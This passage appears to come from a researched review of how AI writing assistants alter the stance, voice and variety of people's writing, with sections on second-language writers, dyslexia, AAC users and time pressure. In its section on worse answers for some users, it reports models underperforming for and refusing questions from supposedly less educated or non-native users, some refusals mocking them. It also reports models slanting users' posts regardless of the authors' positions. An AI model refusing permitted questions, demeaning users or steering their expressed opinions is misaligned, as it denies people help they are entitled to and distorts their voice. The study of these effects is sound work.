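Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone. They did not find the writing significantly easier. The British participants similarly disliked some effects of AI text but preferred it overall.

Even if heavy use does cause neutrality, both findings can be right because the assistants received different information. In the British experiment, the model always received the writer's position in some form, so it could express that position more forcefully without having to guess it. In the American experiment, participants could give the model only the question. A model given no position will often discuss both sides, especially if the question invites the answer "up to a point". The British propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19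 vaccination compulsory, called for a clearer choice.

The measures also differ. Röttger and colleagues asked people how extreme the writer seemed and reported the average change. In the American experiment, GPT-4o sorted essays into "for", "against" and "neutral". A set of letters can become more extreme on average even as more of them become neutral. Suppose eight of ten letters start 20 points from the middle of the scale and two start 10 points from it. If an assistant moves the eight to 30 points and the two to zero, the average distance rises from 18 to 24 points, and two letters are now neutral where none were before.

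In this invented case, the assistant would strengthen a clear objection but might remove a faint one, which would be bad for people whose drafts express their position weakly. Neither experiment tests this directly, since one did not report results by the writer's language and the other recruited only native speakers. Researchers could test it by giving people of different language proficiency the same position to defend, having an assistant rewrite their drafts, and counting how often the rewrites keep that position.

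### Less variety between writers

Rewriting also makes texts more alike, as inline suggestions did with the Indian and American texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers, all from before ChatGPT. It scored the complexity of each text and measured how widely the scores varied.

In most of the tests, the variance fell significantly, by between 21% and 50%. GPT-3.5 reduced the variance of the Reddit stories by about 25% even when asked to correct only syntax and grammar. One exception was Llama 3, whose grammar edits increased the variance of the scientific texts, though not significantly. These models are much older than current ones, so the exact percentages may no longer apply.

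The researchers also tested whether software could still infer people's traits from rewritten versions of their texts. They trained classifiers on original texts by people whose age, gender, politics and personality they knew, then applied them to the rewritten versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy score fell by about 0.06. For political affiliation it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where guessing would score 0.49, so some clues about the writers survived. The classifiers' mistakes were skewed towards labelling the writers of rewritten texts as older, male or Democrats.

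Human readers' ratings in the British experiment also became significantly more similar on 22 of 29 attributes. When an assistant rewrites a second-language writer's draft, it may remove clumsy wording that could have prompted a reader to ask what the writer meant.

It is harder to tell how much AI has reduced variety in ordinary writing. The researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news and scientific papers. Rising AI use significantly predicted the decline in the stories and papers, but not in the news. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, so the controlled rewriting test is better evidence that the tools themselves reduce variety.

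### From edited posts to public opinion

If an assistant shifts many people's texts in the same direction, it could also change what they think others believe. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how AI models change posts, then used a mathematical model to calculate what might happen if people read those posts on a social network.

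Nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, drafted posts from written arguments or improved existing posts. The posts covered 13 topics, such as abortion, feminism and gun control. The models were told to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the main test except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The researchers had balanced the posts between supporters and opponents, so the model wasn't simply strengthening whatever people had written. Other models mostly showed similar patterns, although some shifts were not statistically significant.

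The opinions a model gave when asked did not reliably predict how it edited. The models expressed favourable opinions about atheism when asked directly, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. Someone who checks an assistant's politics by asking for its opinion could therefore miss how it changes other people's texts.

The analysis included only rewrites that kept the author's position, because people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted them. But no human writers took part, so the experiment did not measure how many would have accepted the changes. The British results suggest that most would have made few edits. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a similar tool for improving posts, then withdrew it.

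The second step is a calculation, not an observation of real people changing their minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted an established model of social influence, in which people hold on to part of their original opinion and take the rest from the people they follow:

**new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read**

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The assistant changes the posts before others read them. In the simplest version, it pulls every opinion towards a fixed point ν:

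**opinion in the edited post = m × author's opinion + (1 − m) × ν**

The closer m is to 1, the less the assistant changes. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone's posts go through the assistant and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final change in average opinion is the effect of editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by:

**(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))**

Suppose residents' average support for the street closure is 0.40 and the assistant pulls posts towards 0.80. With m = 0.9, one round of editing raises the average in the posts by 0.04, to 0.44. With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so residents' average opinion eventually rises by almost 0.08. The effect grows because people who read the edited posts become slightly more supportive, and the assistant then edits their next posts too. If residents are very stubborn, the multiplier falls below 1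 and the final change is smaller than the original edit.

The researchers also simulated opinions on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using Gemma's measured edits instead of the simple formula. When 60% of users had the assistant edit their posts, the long-run change in average opinion on abortion was as much as 8.9 times the effect of a single round of editing. That ratio was the largest among the populations they tried and may not be typical. The network and Gemma's edits were real, but the researchers chose the users' starting opinions, their stubbornness and the share who used the assistant.

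The calculation also assumes that users of the assistant have every post edited and that readers treat the edited text as the author's opinion. It leaves out the possibility that writers change their own minds after adopting that text, which could make the effect larger. The simple formula moves all opinions closer together, which conflicts with Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI made writers seem more extreme on average. The simulations do not require opinions to converge, because they use the changes measured in Gemma's edits.

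The simulations choose the assistant's users at random. In reality, people who find English difficult may be more likely to use an assistant, as the figures for scientific papers suggest. If so, an assistant that favoured the street closure would alter more letters from second-language residents than from native speakers. The council could then overestimate support for the closure among second-language residents, even if none of them had changed their mind.

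## Low literacy, dyslexia and communication aids

Most second-language writers have another language in which they read and write well. Someone with low literacy or dyslexia may not, in which case a translation would not help them check an assistant's text. Some people who use communication aids, by contrast, read easily but need several seconds to produce each letter. Research on these groups covers how much AI text people use, how accurately models answer them and how users feel about the tools. None of the studies measured attitude shift, so they can show why someone might come to depend on an assistant, but not whether it changes their opinions.

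### Low literacy and local schooling

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the largest source of data, 687,241 complaints about banks and other financial companies to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. As in the study of biomedical papers, they estimated the AI share of the text as a whole. The estimate rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT, which is the method's error rate, to 17.7% by August 2024.

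The researchers then compared areas above and below the state median for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. In the third quarter of 2024, the AI share was 19.9% in the less educated areas and 17.4% in the more educated ones. The gap was slightly larger within highly urban areas, at 21.4% against 17.8%. Most earlier technologies spread first among more educated people, so Liang and colleagues suggest that language models may be helping people who were at a disadvantage when they complained.

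That is plausible, but data about areas can't show which individuals used AI. Suppose half the people who complain in one area have degrees, and AI writes 18% of the graduates' text and 16% of everyone else's. If all complaints are equally long, the area's share is 17%. In a second area, only a fifth of complainants have degrees, and the shares are 22% and 19.5%, which gives 20% overall. The less educated area has a higher share of AI text, yet graduates use AI more in both areas. This could happen if an advice charity in the second area drafts complaints with ChatGPT.

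Large differences between states make such local explanations hard to rule out. The estimated share ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, although small samples may explain some of the extremes. The gap between more and less educated areas was only 2.5 percentage points.

Lacking a degree is also a poor indicator of low literacy, since many people without one read and write well. The people who struggle most with reading and writing may never submit a written complaint, in which case they would be missing from the data.

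Even with a record of each complainant's schooling, the data would show only who used AI, not how susceptible they were to its influence. Like the figures for scientific papers, the AI share measures adoption, not acceptance, accuracy, authorship or stance.

### Whether models give some people worse answers

People with little schooling may also get worse help from the same model. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. Before each question, they inserted a short biography of the supposed user, which varied in education, English proficiency or country of origin.

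On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, but GPT-4's decline was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users. Some refusals imitated broken English. In other cases, Claude declined because the question seemed too technical for someone with that background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

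Poole-Dayan and colleagues used generated biographies instead of real users, and they acknowledge that these may exaggerate the effect by caricaturing people. Few people introduce themselves with such a biography before asking a question. However, some assistants remember details from earlier conversations, so a user who once mentioned leaving school early might be affected without mentioning it again.

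Differences were much smaller in a test that used text written by real people. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. On questions with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers.

The gap reversed when models had to infer the rating a food reviewer intended. GPT-4o was right 77% of the time for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers. When it misread a native speaker's review, it usually overestimated the intended rating. A writing assistant that misjudges how strongly someone feels may also rewrite their opinion badly.

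When Reusens and colleagues correctly told the models whether the writer was a native speaker, every model did significantly better on the objective questions for native speakers. The two studies suggest that a description of the user can affect a model more than the user's own English does. But everyone who wrote prompts for the second study had at least high-school-level English, so that study cannot show how models handle text by people with low literacy. Both studies also used old models, so neither is good evidence about how the assistants of late 2026 treat these users.

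### How word prediction helps with dyslexia

Some adults with dyslexia find writing harder than reading. Word prediction helps by letting them recognize a word instead of spelling it in full. A shopkeeper who cannot spell "deliveries" can type "del" and look for the word in a list.

Dyslexia can make it hard to read a list of suggested words and choose the right one. If the list offers "delivers", "deliveries" and "delivered", a writer with dyslexia has to tell apart three words that look alike. Ordinary spellcheckers often miss a wrong choice because each word is correctly spelled. They often miss confusion between "hear" and "here" for the same reason.

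Reading a list of suggested words takes time even for people without dyslexia. *Touch-Typing Detection Using Eyewear* describes research suggesting that prediction can slow people down on a physical keyboard, because they have to look away from the text they are copying. Prediction made typing faster when people already had to look at the screen to type. *Exploring the impact of word prediction assistive features on smartphone keyboards* found that prediction did not make blind users significantly faster, partly because they typed a few letters and then stopped to search the suggestions. Prediction is therefore most useful when finding a word in the list is easier than typing it, but both can be difficult for someone with dyslexia.

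Other research on dyslexia suggests that it matters whether the reader or the software makes the final choice of word. *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler et al., 2022) describes a study in which readers with dyslexia benefited from seeing a simple synonym beside a difficult word but struggled when the software replaced the difficult word automatically.

### An email assistant for adults with dyslexia

LaMPost was a prototype email editor that used LaMDA, a Google language model from before ChatGPT. It could summarise the main idea of each paragraph, suggest how to change a passage, or rewrite it following an instruction such as "to be more polite". It could also write a subject line and read text aloud.

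Goodman and colleagues tested an email-writing assistant with 19 adults in the United States and Canada, 14 of whom had a formal diagnosis of dyslexia. Participants spent up to 25 minutes writing real emails, then rated statements about the system from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Average agreement was 5.5 that the system was useful and 5.6 that they felt in control of the email. Many said they felt in control because they made the final decision about each change.

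Accuracy was a bigger problem. Thirteen people complained about inaccurate or irrelevant rewrites. One suggestion added a "nice patio" that was not in the original email, and the writer wondered whether he would notice the next invented detail. When another participant was writing to tell someone they would not be invited to an event, LaMPost proposed a subject line that began with "Invitation to".

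An invented detail could also give a writer a new idea. One participant was telling a friend about local schools when LaMPost added that the participant had also asked about them on Facebook. The participant, who never used Facebook, found this unnerving but then thought it would be a good place to ask. The participant rejected the sentence but still considered the idea, as some people did in the *Reactive Writers* interviews.

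Because the model made so many mistakes, LaMPost offered up to 15 versions of a passage. This improved the chance that one would be right but gave people with reading difficulties much more to read. Twelve participants objected to the number of choices, and most wanted only a few. Others found the long list useful because most of the options were slightly wrong. A more accurate model could offer fewer versions, but writers would still have to check them. Reading the text aloud would help with the words, though not necessarily with the tone.

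One participant could not judge tone. He said that professional, casual and romantic versions of a sentence would all look the same to him, so if the system offered to make it more businesslike, "I'm going to accept whatever you're offering me." This is the study's clearest description of how a writing difficulty might increase susceptibility, but it is one man's prediction about himself. He also liked being able to adapt an email to its reader, which he found hard to do alone.

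The ratings and interviews covered usefulness, perceived accuracy and control. No people without dyslexia took part, so acceptance rates cannot be compared between the two groups. The researchers also did not measure whether the emails took on a stance that the writers did not hold. LaMDA's errors are weak evidence about current models, but writers who cannot easily recognize tone still have to judge it.

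### How people write with communication aids

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods people use when they cannot rely on speech. A person may write a message and show it on a screen or have a device speak it. Some aids organise words and phrases into pages of cells, each with text, a picture or an icon. *Telling tales* describes another system, in which a sequence of up to three icons produces a stored word or phrase. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who don't read can use symbols or speech sounds, and that software can predict those too.

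Many people spell out messages by touch, eye movement or a single switch. With eye gaze, a person looks at letters on an on-screen keyboard. With a switch, the software highlights rows and then columns of letters, and the person presses the switch to choose, so each letter takes at least two presses.

These methods are slower than speech, which typically runs at 125 to 185 words a minute. According to *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), nonspeaking AAC users often write fewer than 10 words a minute and average about 5. Other estimates range from 2 to 18, depending on the person and the method. The conversation may have changed topic before a user finishes writing a joke or an objection.

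Software can help by reducing the number of actions. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) measures this with the keystroke-saving rate:

**keystroke-saving rate = 1 − (actions taken ÷ characters in the phrase)**

The study tested SpeakFaster, a system in which people type only the first letter of each word. For example, "ishpitb" can produce "I saw him play in the bedroom", which has 29 characters including spaces. Actions include key presses and the clicks needed to choose or correct a suggestion, but not the final click to speak the phrase aloud. The table compares SpeakFaster with the theoretical limits for word-by-word prediction, calculated as in *ChatBCI* (2024), a study of typing with brain signals.

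| Way of entering the phrase | Actions | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Letter by letter | 29 | 0% |
| Ideal word completion: type one letter, then select the word | 14 | 52% |
| Ideal word prediction: select each word without typing | 7 | 76% |
| Initials, if SpeakFaster finds the phrase | 7 | 76% |
| Initials, if one word is wrong | 10 | 66% |

In the last row, SpeakFaster offers "backyard" instead of "bedroom". The person selects the phrase, then the wrong word, then its replacement, which adds three actions.

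Fewer actions do not always save time, because people also have to read the suggestions, which the formula does not count. *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* cites studies in which word completion greatly reduced switch presses but did not make people write faster. Word completion may still be worth using, since pressing a switch repeatedly is tiring.

### Why it costs more to reject a suggestion

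Suppose a resident who types with eye gaze has written "Closing the street to cars would", and the assistant suggests "make the area safer and more welcoming for families". The resident wants to write "delay my carer's visits" instead. Typing those 23 characters takes about 55 seconds at five words a minute, counting five characters as a word. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs about 7 seconds, and someone typing two words a minute needs more than two minutes. All three can accept the suggestion with a single action.

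The slower a person types, the more time they lose by choosing their own words instead of accepting a suggestion. Reading the suggestion may also slow them down more. A touch typist can keep typing while glancing at it, but an eye-gaze user needs their eyes for both typing and reading.

Mistakenly accepting a suggestion also costs slow typists more time. If correcting it takes four actions, someone typing 40 words a minute loses just over a second, while someone typing five words a minute loses nearly 10 seconds. Frisch and colleagues argue that researchers should record when AAC users accept a "close-enough" prediction and when they feel compelled to edit it. They also suggest that people may accept longer predictions as they get tired. If so, acceptance could rise during a conversation without any increase in trust or agreement. They propose this as something to consider when evaluating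 these tools and don't test it experimentally.

As with rewriting tools, influence also depends on how much the person supplies. Someone who types the first letter of each word in a sentence already has the sentence in mind and can check the result against it, unlike someone who asks for a complete reply.

### Faster conversation

Even imperfect suggestions can greatly speed up writing for people who type this slowly. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) tested SpeakFaster with two people who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. They typed 29% to 60% faster than with conventional predictions. In a separate test, 19 people who did not use AAC needed fewer actions to type with SpeakFaster, but their speed was about the same as without it.

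Two people are too few to predict how much others would gain, but the contrast makes sense. Reading five suggestions can use up the time saved when each keystroke takes a fraction of a second, but it saves time overall when each takes several seconds.

SpeakFaster also used earlier turns of the conversation to predict the phrase. In simulations with an ideal user, it found about two thirds of the replies from initials alone when it had this context, but only about half as many without it. The best version saved 66% of actions, compared with 48% for conventional word prediction.

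In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) try a language model's suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. The participants thought the suggestions could save time as well as physical and mental effort, but wanted the phrases to match their own style.

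*Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people judge an AAC user's competence partly by how well the user's replies are timed to the conversation. Without help, a user may manage only a three-word answer, or none, before the subject changes. A tool that speeds up replies can therefore give them more say, even if the software supplies some of the wording.

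Weinberg and his colleagues had five AAC users test four interfaces for making timely jokes. One interface generated complete jokes from the recent conversation. It gave users very little control, but some liked it best because it was simple. Earlier studies had found AAC users reluctant to hand decisions to AI, but the users in those studies were not trying to make timely jokes.

### Whose words they are

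In the joke experiment, a researcher asked one participant what she thought of pineapple on pizza. She let the AI answer, which called the combination delicious and compared it to a dance party. The researchers were surprised that she did not give her own preference, though she may have wanted to be funny. When they later asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she said, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it".

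Others used the same interface very differently. One participant asked for new suggestions at least 24 times but used only three, all with edits, and otherwise typed their own jokes. Another typed every comment himself, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. He may not have been objecting to their content, so a low acceptance rate does not always mean someone is resisting influence.

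*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, describes what it is like to live with such suggestions. Its lead author, who has used AAC for more than a decade, collected almost 20,000 of his own messages. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on most of them, and he used the resulting assistant for three months in 2025.

He accepted text from it in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. This is the share of messages, not of suggestions, since nearly every word he typed prompted a new suggestion. The accepted text averaged 7.5 words per message. If his messages were as long as those he had collected earlier, the assistant supplied about 2% of his words. Messages with accepted suggestions averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 for the others, but the speeds varied widely and he may have accepted help mostly where his next words were easy to predict.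 He also types much faster than most AAC users, so he had less time to lose by refusing suggestions.

The assistant was most useful when he explained his research, and it helped him "shine" in front of new colleagues. It could also switch between English and Argentine Spanish when he did. In a conversation with a Venezuelan acquaintance, he typed 8 of the 25 words in one message and found that the result expressed exactly what he meant.

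In another case, he accepted the assistant's ending to a sentence about a study because it was accurate and helpful, though he had not intended to say it. Over time he noticed the assistant "subtly steering dialogue" towards familiar subjects and vocabulary. Training it on his own messages had not prevented this. He had held back swear words and dark jokes while the software was recording him, and the team had filtered out more before training, so the model learned from messages that were politer than his usual ones.

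Some suggestions affected conversations even when he didn't accept them. He usually shows people his phone as he types, and they sometimes mistook the grey text for his own words. In a professional setting, for instance, a suggestion mentioned his religion. Someone typing alone could have rejected it before anyone saw it. A friend told him that he now always wondered whether he was talking to him or to the AI.

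Doubts about authorship can therefore harm AAC users even when they have chosen every word. Frisch and colleagues warn that conversation partners may wrongly believe that AI controls the message. In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the AAC software company AssistiveWare, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) write that professionals worry about authorship, while AAC users are concerned with style and tone. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes a fear among both users and professionals that AI will make AAC users sound alike.

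People who write with help can still control the text. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, Preece, Sullivan and colleagues explain how they wrote a research paper whose first author, Preece, uses AAC and does not read. They combined sentences Preece had already composed with remarks from their discussions, then went through each section together and rewrote it until Preece was satisfied. Each section was only about a hundred words long, so they could work on it word by word. Preece kept control by hearing the text and having people willing to change it, which takes far longer than accepting a suggestion.

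These studies of communication aids measured speed, use of suggestions and users' feelings about authorship, but not users' opinions on a disputed subject before and after using an assistant. Their small samples would also make such a test difficult. In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations. A simple two-group experiment would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. Few researchers could recruit that many AAC users, but testing each person several times, with and without an assistant and on different topics, would require fewer people.

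## Writing under time pressure

Someone who types with their eyes writes slowly even with an afternoon free, while a fast typist may have only four minutes before a consultation closes. Writing times alone cannot show who was under pressure, because at least four factors affect them.

An imposed deadline is a time limit that someone else sets. A hurried choice is a decision made faster than necessary, with or without a deadline. Slow typing comes from a person's skill, body or equipment, and these causes can lead people to use suggestions even when they have no time limit. For example, *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) cites research in which typists relied more on the suggestion list when they were unsure of a spelling.

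Low effort is a particular problem in paid experiments because participants paid a fixed sum earn more per hour by finishing early. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task that took 5.9 minutes on average, or about $15 an hour. A participant who wants to move on to the next paid task may care much less about what they write than a resident with four minutes left cares about what the letter says.

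### Fast writers and slanted posts

To see whether people had accepted suggestions without much thought, Jakesch and colleagues split the posts about social media by writing time. They scored a sentence as 1 if it argued that social media is good for society, −1 if it argued the opposite, and 0 if it argued both or neither. Across all writing times, posts written with a slanted assistant scored 0.29 further in the assistant's direction than the control group's. The gap was 0.38 for posts finished in under 160 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.45) and 0.20 for those that took four to six minutes (0.13 to 0.27). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

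This does not show that time pressure makes people easier to influence, because the writers had no deadline and chose their own pace. The fast group may have contained more people with weak opinions or little interest in the task. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers assigned the assistant, not the writing time, and the assistant could change how long people took.

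Accepting suggested text can shorten a writing task. Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) found that professional translators working from English into Hindi took 63% less time when they corrected a machine's draft than when they translated from scratch. Suppose two people are each producing a five-sentence post, and each needs 40 seconds to write a sentence. The first writes all five sentences and takes 200 seconds. The second writes three, accepts two slanted suggestions at 10 seconds each, and takes 140 seconds. Neither person hurried, but the second post falls into the fast group because its writer accepted slanted text.

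It is unclear how much of the 0.38 this explains. In the *Reactive Writers* logs, the average time saving was small, but that average includes people who spent time reading suggestions and then rejected them, so those who accepted many may have saved much more. Suggestions can also slow people down. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, writers took 196 seconds without suggestions and 247 seconds with lists of six.

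### Puzzles and diagnoses against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Under time pressure, a timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could go past it. The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

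In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice before answering, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it was gone, which made the comparison less clear.

The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. With timers, overreliance on advice shown first rose from 41% to 59%. Average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds, but the accuracy score fell only from 77% to 74%, compared with a fall from 66% to 51% without AI. Following the advice was therefore a reasonable way to cope with the timer, because the advice was usually good.

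Time pressure had less effect when people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, which Swaroop and colleagues call a marginal increase. They also describe an experiment that used this order, from *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023). Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently raise their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider it usually lowered their reliance. A plausible explanation is that hurried people do whatever takes the least work, which is to keep their own answer once they have one.

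Pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 native English speakers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time. In one condition, participants earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit made them less likely to correct their own mistakes after good advice and more likely to abandon correct answers after bad advice. The limit also led them to hurry more than they needed to, as they used an average of only 20 seconds per review.

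Haduong and Smith also tested an 80-cent penalty for each wrong answer, which should have discouraged low effort. The penalty did not reliably help people use the advice well, and with ChatGPT's explanations they did slightly worse on both measures.

Two studies from 2026 found, with qualifications, that pressure increased reliance. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports that participants serving customers in a laboratory task were more willing to take an algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster. But they worked faster with an algorithm than without one only when customers arrived quickly and the algorithm was the better of the two tested.

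Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone at first and with AI two weeks later, and half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers calculated how far each expert moved from the first estimate towards the AI's:

**reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)**

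Reliance is 0.5 if the first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and the final one is 50%. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7% with or without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth with it.

The increase in reliance is less certain than it looks because the formula counts movement in any direction. An expert who goes from 40% to 35% when the AI's estimate is 60% has moved away from the advice but still gets a reliance score of 0.17. If people's estimates vary more when they hurry, the score can rise without any extra trust in the AI. A separate model that accounted for direction also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown (0.48 compared with 0.41). This supports the finding, but Rosbach and colleagues did not report a test of the difference.

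### An essay in ten minutes

The experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) comes closest to the situation of someone writing to the council. The 393 participants, all in the United States, imagined being city council members deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay explaining their decision. Some had no AI, while others could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

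| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it at the end, but not significantly higher than those without it. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, although no two groups differed significantly.

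The shorter time limit did not clearly make people use more of the chatbot's wording. Zhi and colleagues matched each essay sentence with the most similar chatbot sentence and counted the words they shared. Among people who had the chatbot throughout and whose essays overlapped with its text at all, the overlap averaged 51% with ten minutes and 49% with 30. But only 32 of the 50 people given ten minutes had any overlap, compared with 44 of the 52 given 30. Counting the essays without overlap as zero lowers the averages to 32% and 42%, so the ten-minute group shared less wording with the chatbot.

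Participants' descriptions of their own approach suggest the opposite. In the hurried group with continuous access, 26% said they put the chatbot's text directly into their essays, compared with at most 13.5% of those with 30 minutes. Perhaps some hurried writers copied more while others had no time to use the chatbot.

Among people without AI, essays written in 30 minutes contained an average of 2.1 more arguments than those written in ten. When the chatbot was available throughout, the extra time increased the number of arguments it had not supplied by only 0.07. A longer deadline may therefore do little to reduce an assistant's influence if people use the assistant from the start.

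The comparison between time limits is weaker than the comparison between kinds of chatbot access. Zhi and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants' chatbot access, but they do not say they randomly assigned people to the 10- and 30-minute groups. They also paid $4 for the shorter study and $8 for the longer one. All participants were fluent in English. The chatbot had no assigned slant, and the study did not test whether it changed anyone's opinion.

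### From answering questions to composing text

In both kinds of task, a ready-made option becomes more attractive when people lack time to think. The order matters in writing too. An inline suggestion appears before the writer has finished the sentence, like advice shown before an answer. A writer who asks for a rewrite already has a draft to fall back on, but if the software replaces that draft with the new version, accepting the rewrite takes the least work.

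The accuracy results do not apply to a letter about a street closure, which has no correct answer. Swaroop's participants lost little by following advice because it was usually right, but a resident who opposes the closure has no such protection when the assistant's suggestions favour it. Overreliance here would mean sending text that departs from one's own view, which researchers can measure only if they know that view beforehand.

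Writers can also cope with a deadline by writing less. A hurried resident can send two blunt sentences and ignore the assistant, whereas someone solving a puzzle still has to give an answer. Experiments often prevent people from writing less. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, asked for at least five sentences, which may have made suggestions more attractive to people in a hurry.

### One deadline for two writers

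The same deadline can be comfortable for one person and tight for another. In the email experiment, native speakers took 168 seconds on average, and non-native speakers took 238. A four-minute limit would have left the average native speaker 72 seconds to reread the email and the average non-native speaker 2 seconds.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect reliance. If accepting a suggestion takes almost no time, the number of words a writer needs from the assistant is:

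**words needed = length of letter − writing speed × (deadline − checking time)**

If the result is negative, the writer needs none. Suppose the retired driver composes 20 words a minute and the shopkeeper 10, and both want to send 100 words and spend two minutes checking them.

| Deadline | Driver needs | Shopkeeper needs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 60 words | 80 words | 20 words |
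| 7 minutes | 0 words | 50 words | 50 words |
| 12 minutes | 0 words | 0 words | 0 words |

In this invented case, the difference is largest at the middle deadline, which puts pressure only on the shopkeeper. A very short deadline pushes both writers towards the assistant, and a long one pushes neither. An experiment that tests only one time limit could therefore miss the difference or exaggerate it.

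Checking also takes longer in a weaker language. If the shopkeeper needs four minutes to check, the assistant has to write 70 words instead of 50 to meet the seven-minute deadline. The shopkeeper could save time by not checking, but would then be less likely to notice a change of meaning or stance.

Time pressure might also make weaker readers rely less on suggestions, because they need time to read them. In the email experiment, non-native speakers took 5.9 seconds to accept a phrase from a list of six, compared with 4.8 for native speakers. Near a deadline, some might stop looking at the list.

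The same experiment shows why writing time is a poor measure of haste. Non-native speakers took longer but used more suggested words. Splitting participants by writing time would put many of them in the slow group, together with native speakers who wrote carefully and accepted few suggestions. A better measure would compare each person's time with how long they need to write a similar text without help.

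### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines a randomly assigned deadline, a range of language proficiency and an assistant with a known stance. A suitable experiment would first test participants' English, record their opinions on a local issue and time them as they wrote a short text unaided. Some weeks later, they would write to a council about a proposal, using an assistant that either favoured or opposed it.

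The researchers would randomly assign participants to write with no time limit, a common limit of, say, six minutes, or a personal limit, such as three quarters of the time they had previously needed to write unaided. If non-native writers take on more of the slant only under the common limit, the likely reason is that it leaves them less time. If they also do so under the personal limit, difficulty judging the text becomes a more likely explanation.

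All participants would receive the same pay and stay for the same length of time, so nobody would gain by finishing early. The researchers would compare people by their assigned deadline, not by how long they took, and count the suggestions shown as well as those accepted.

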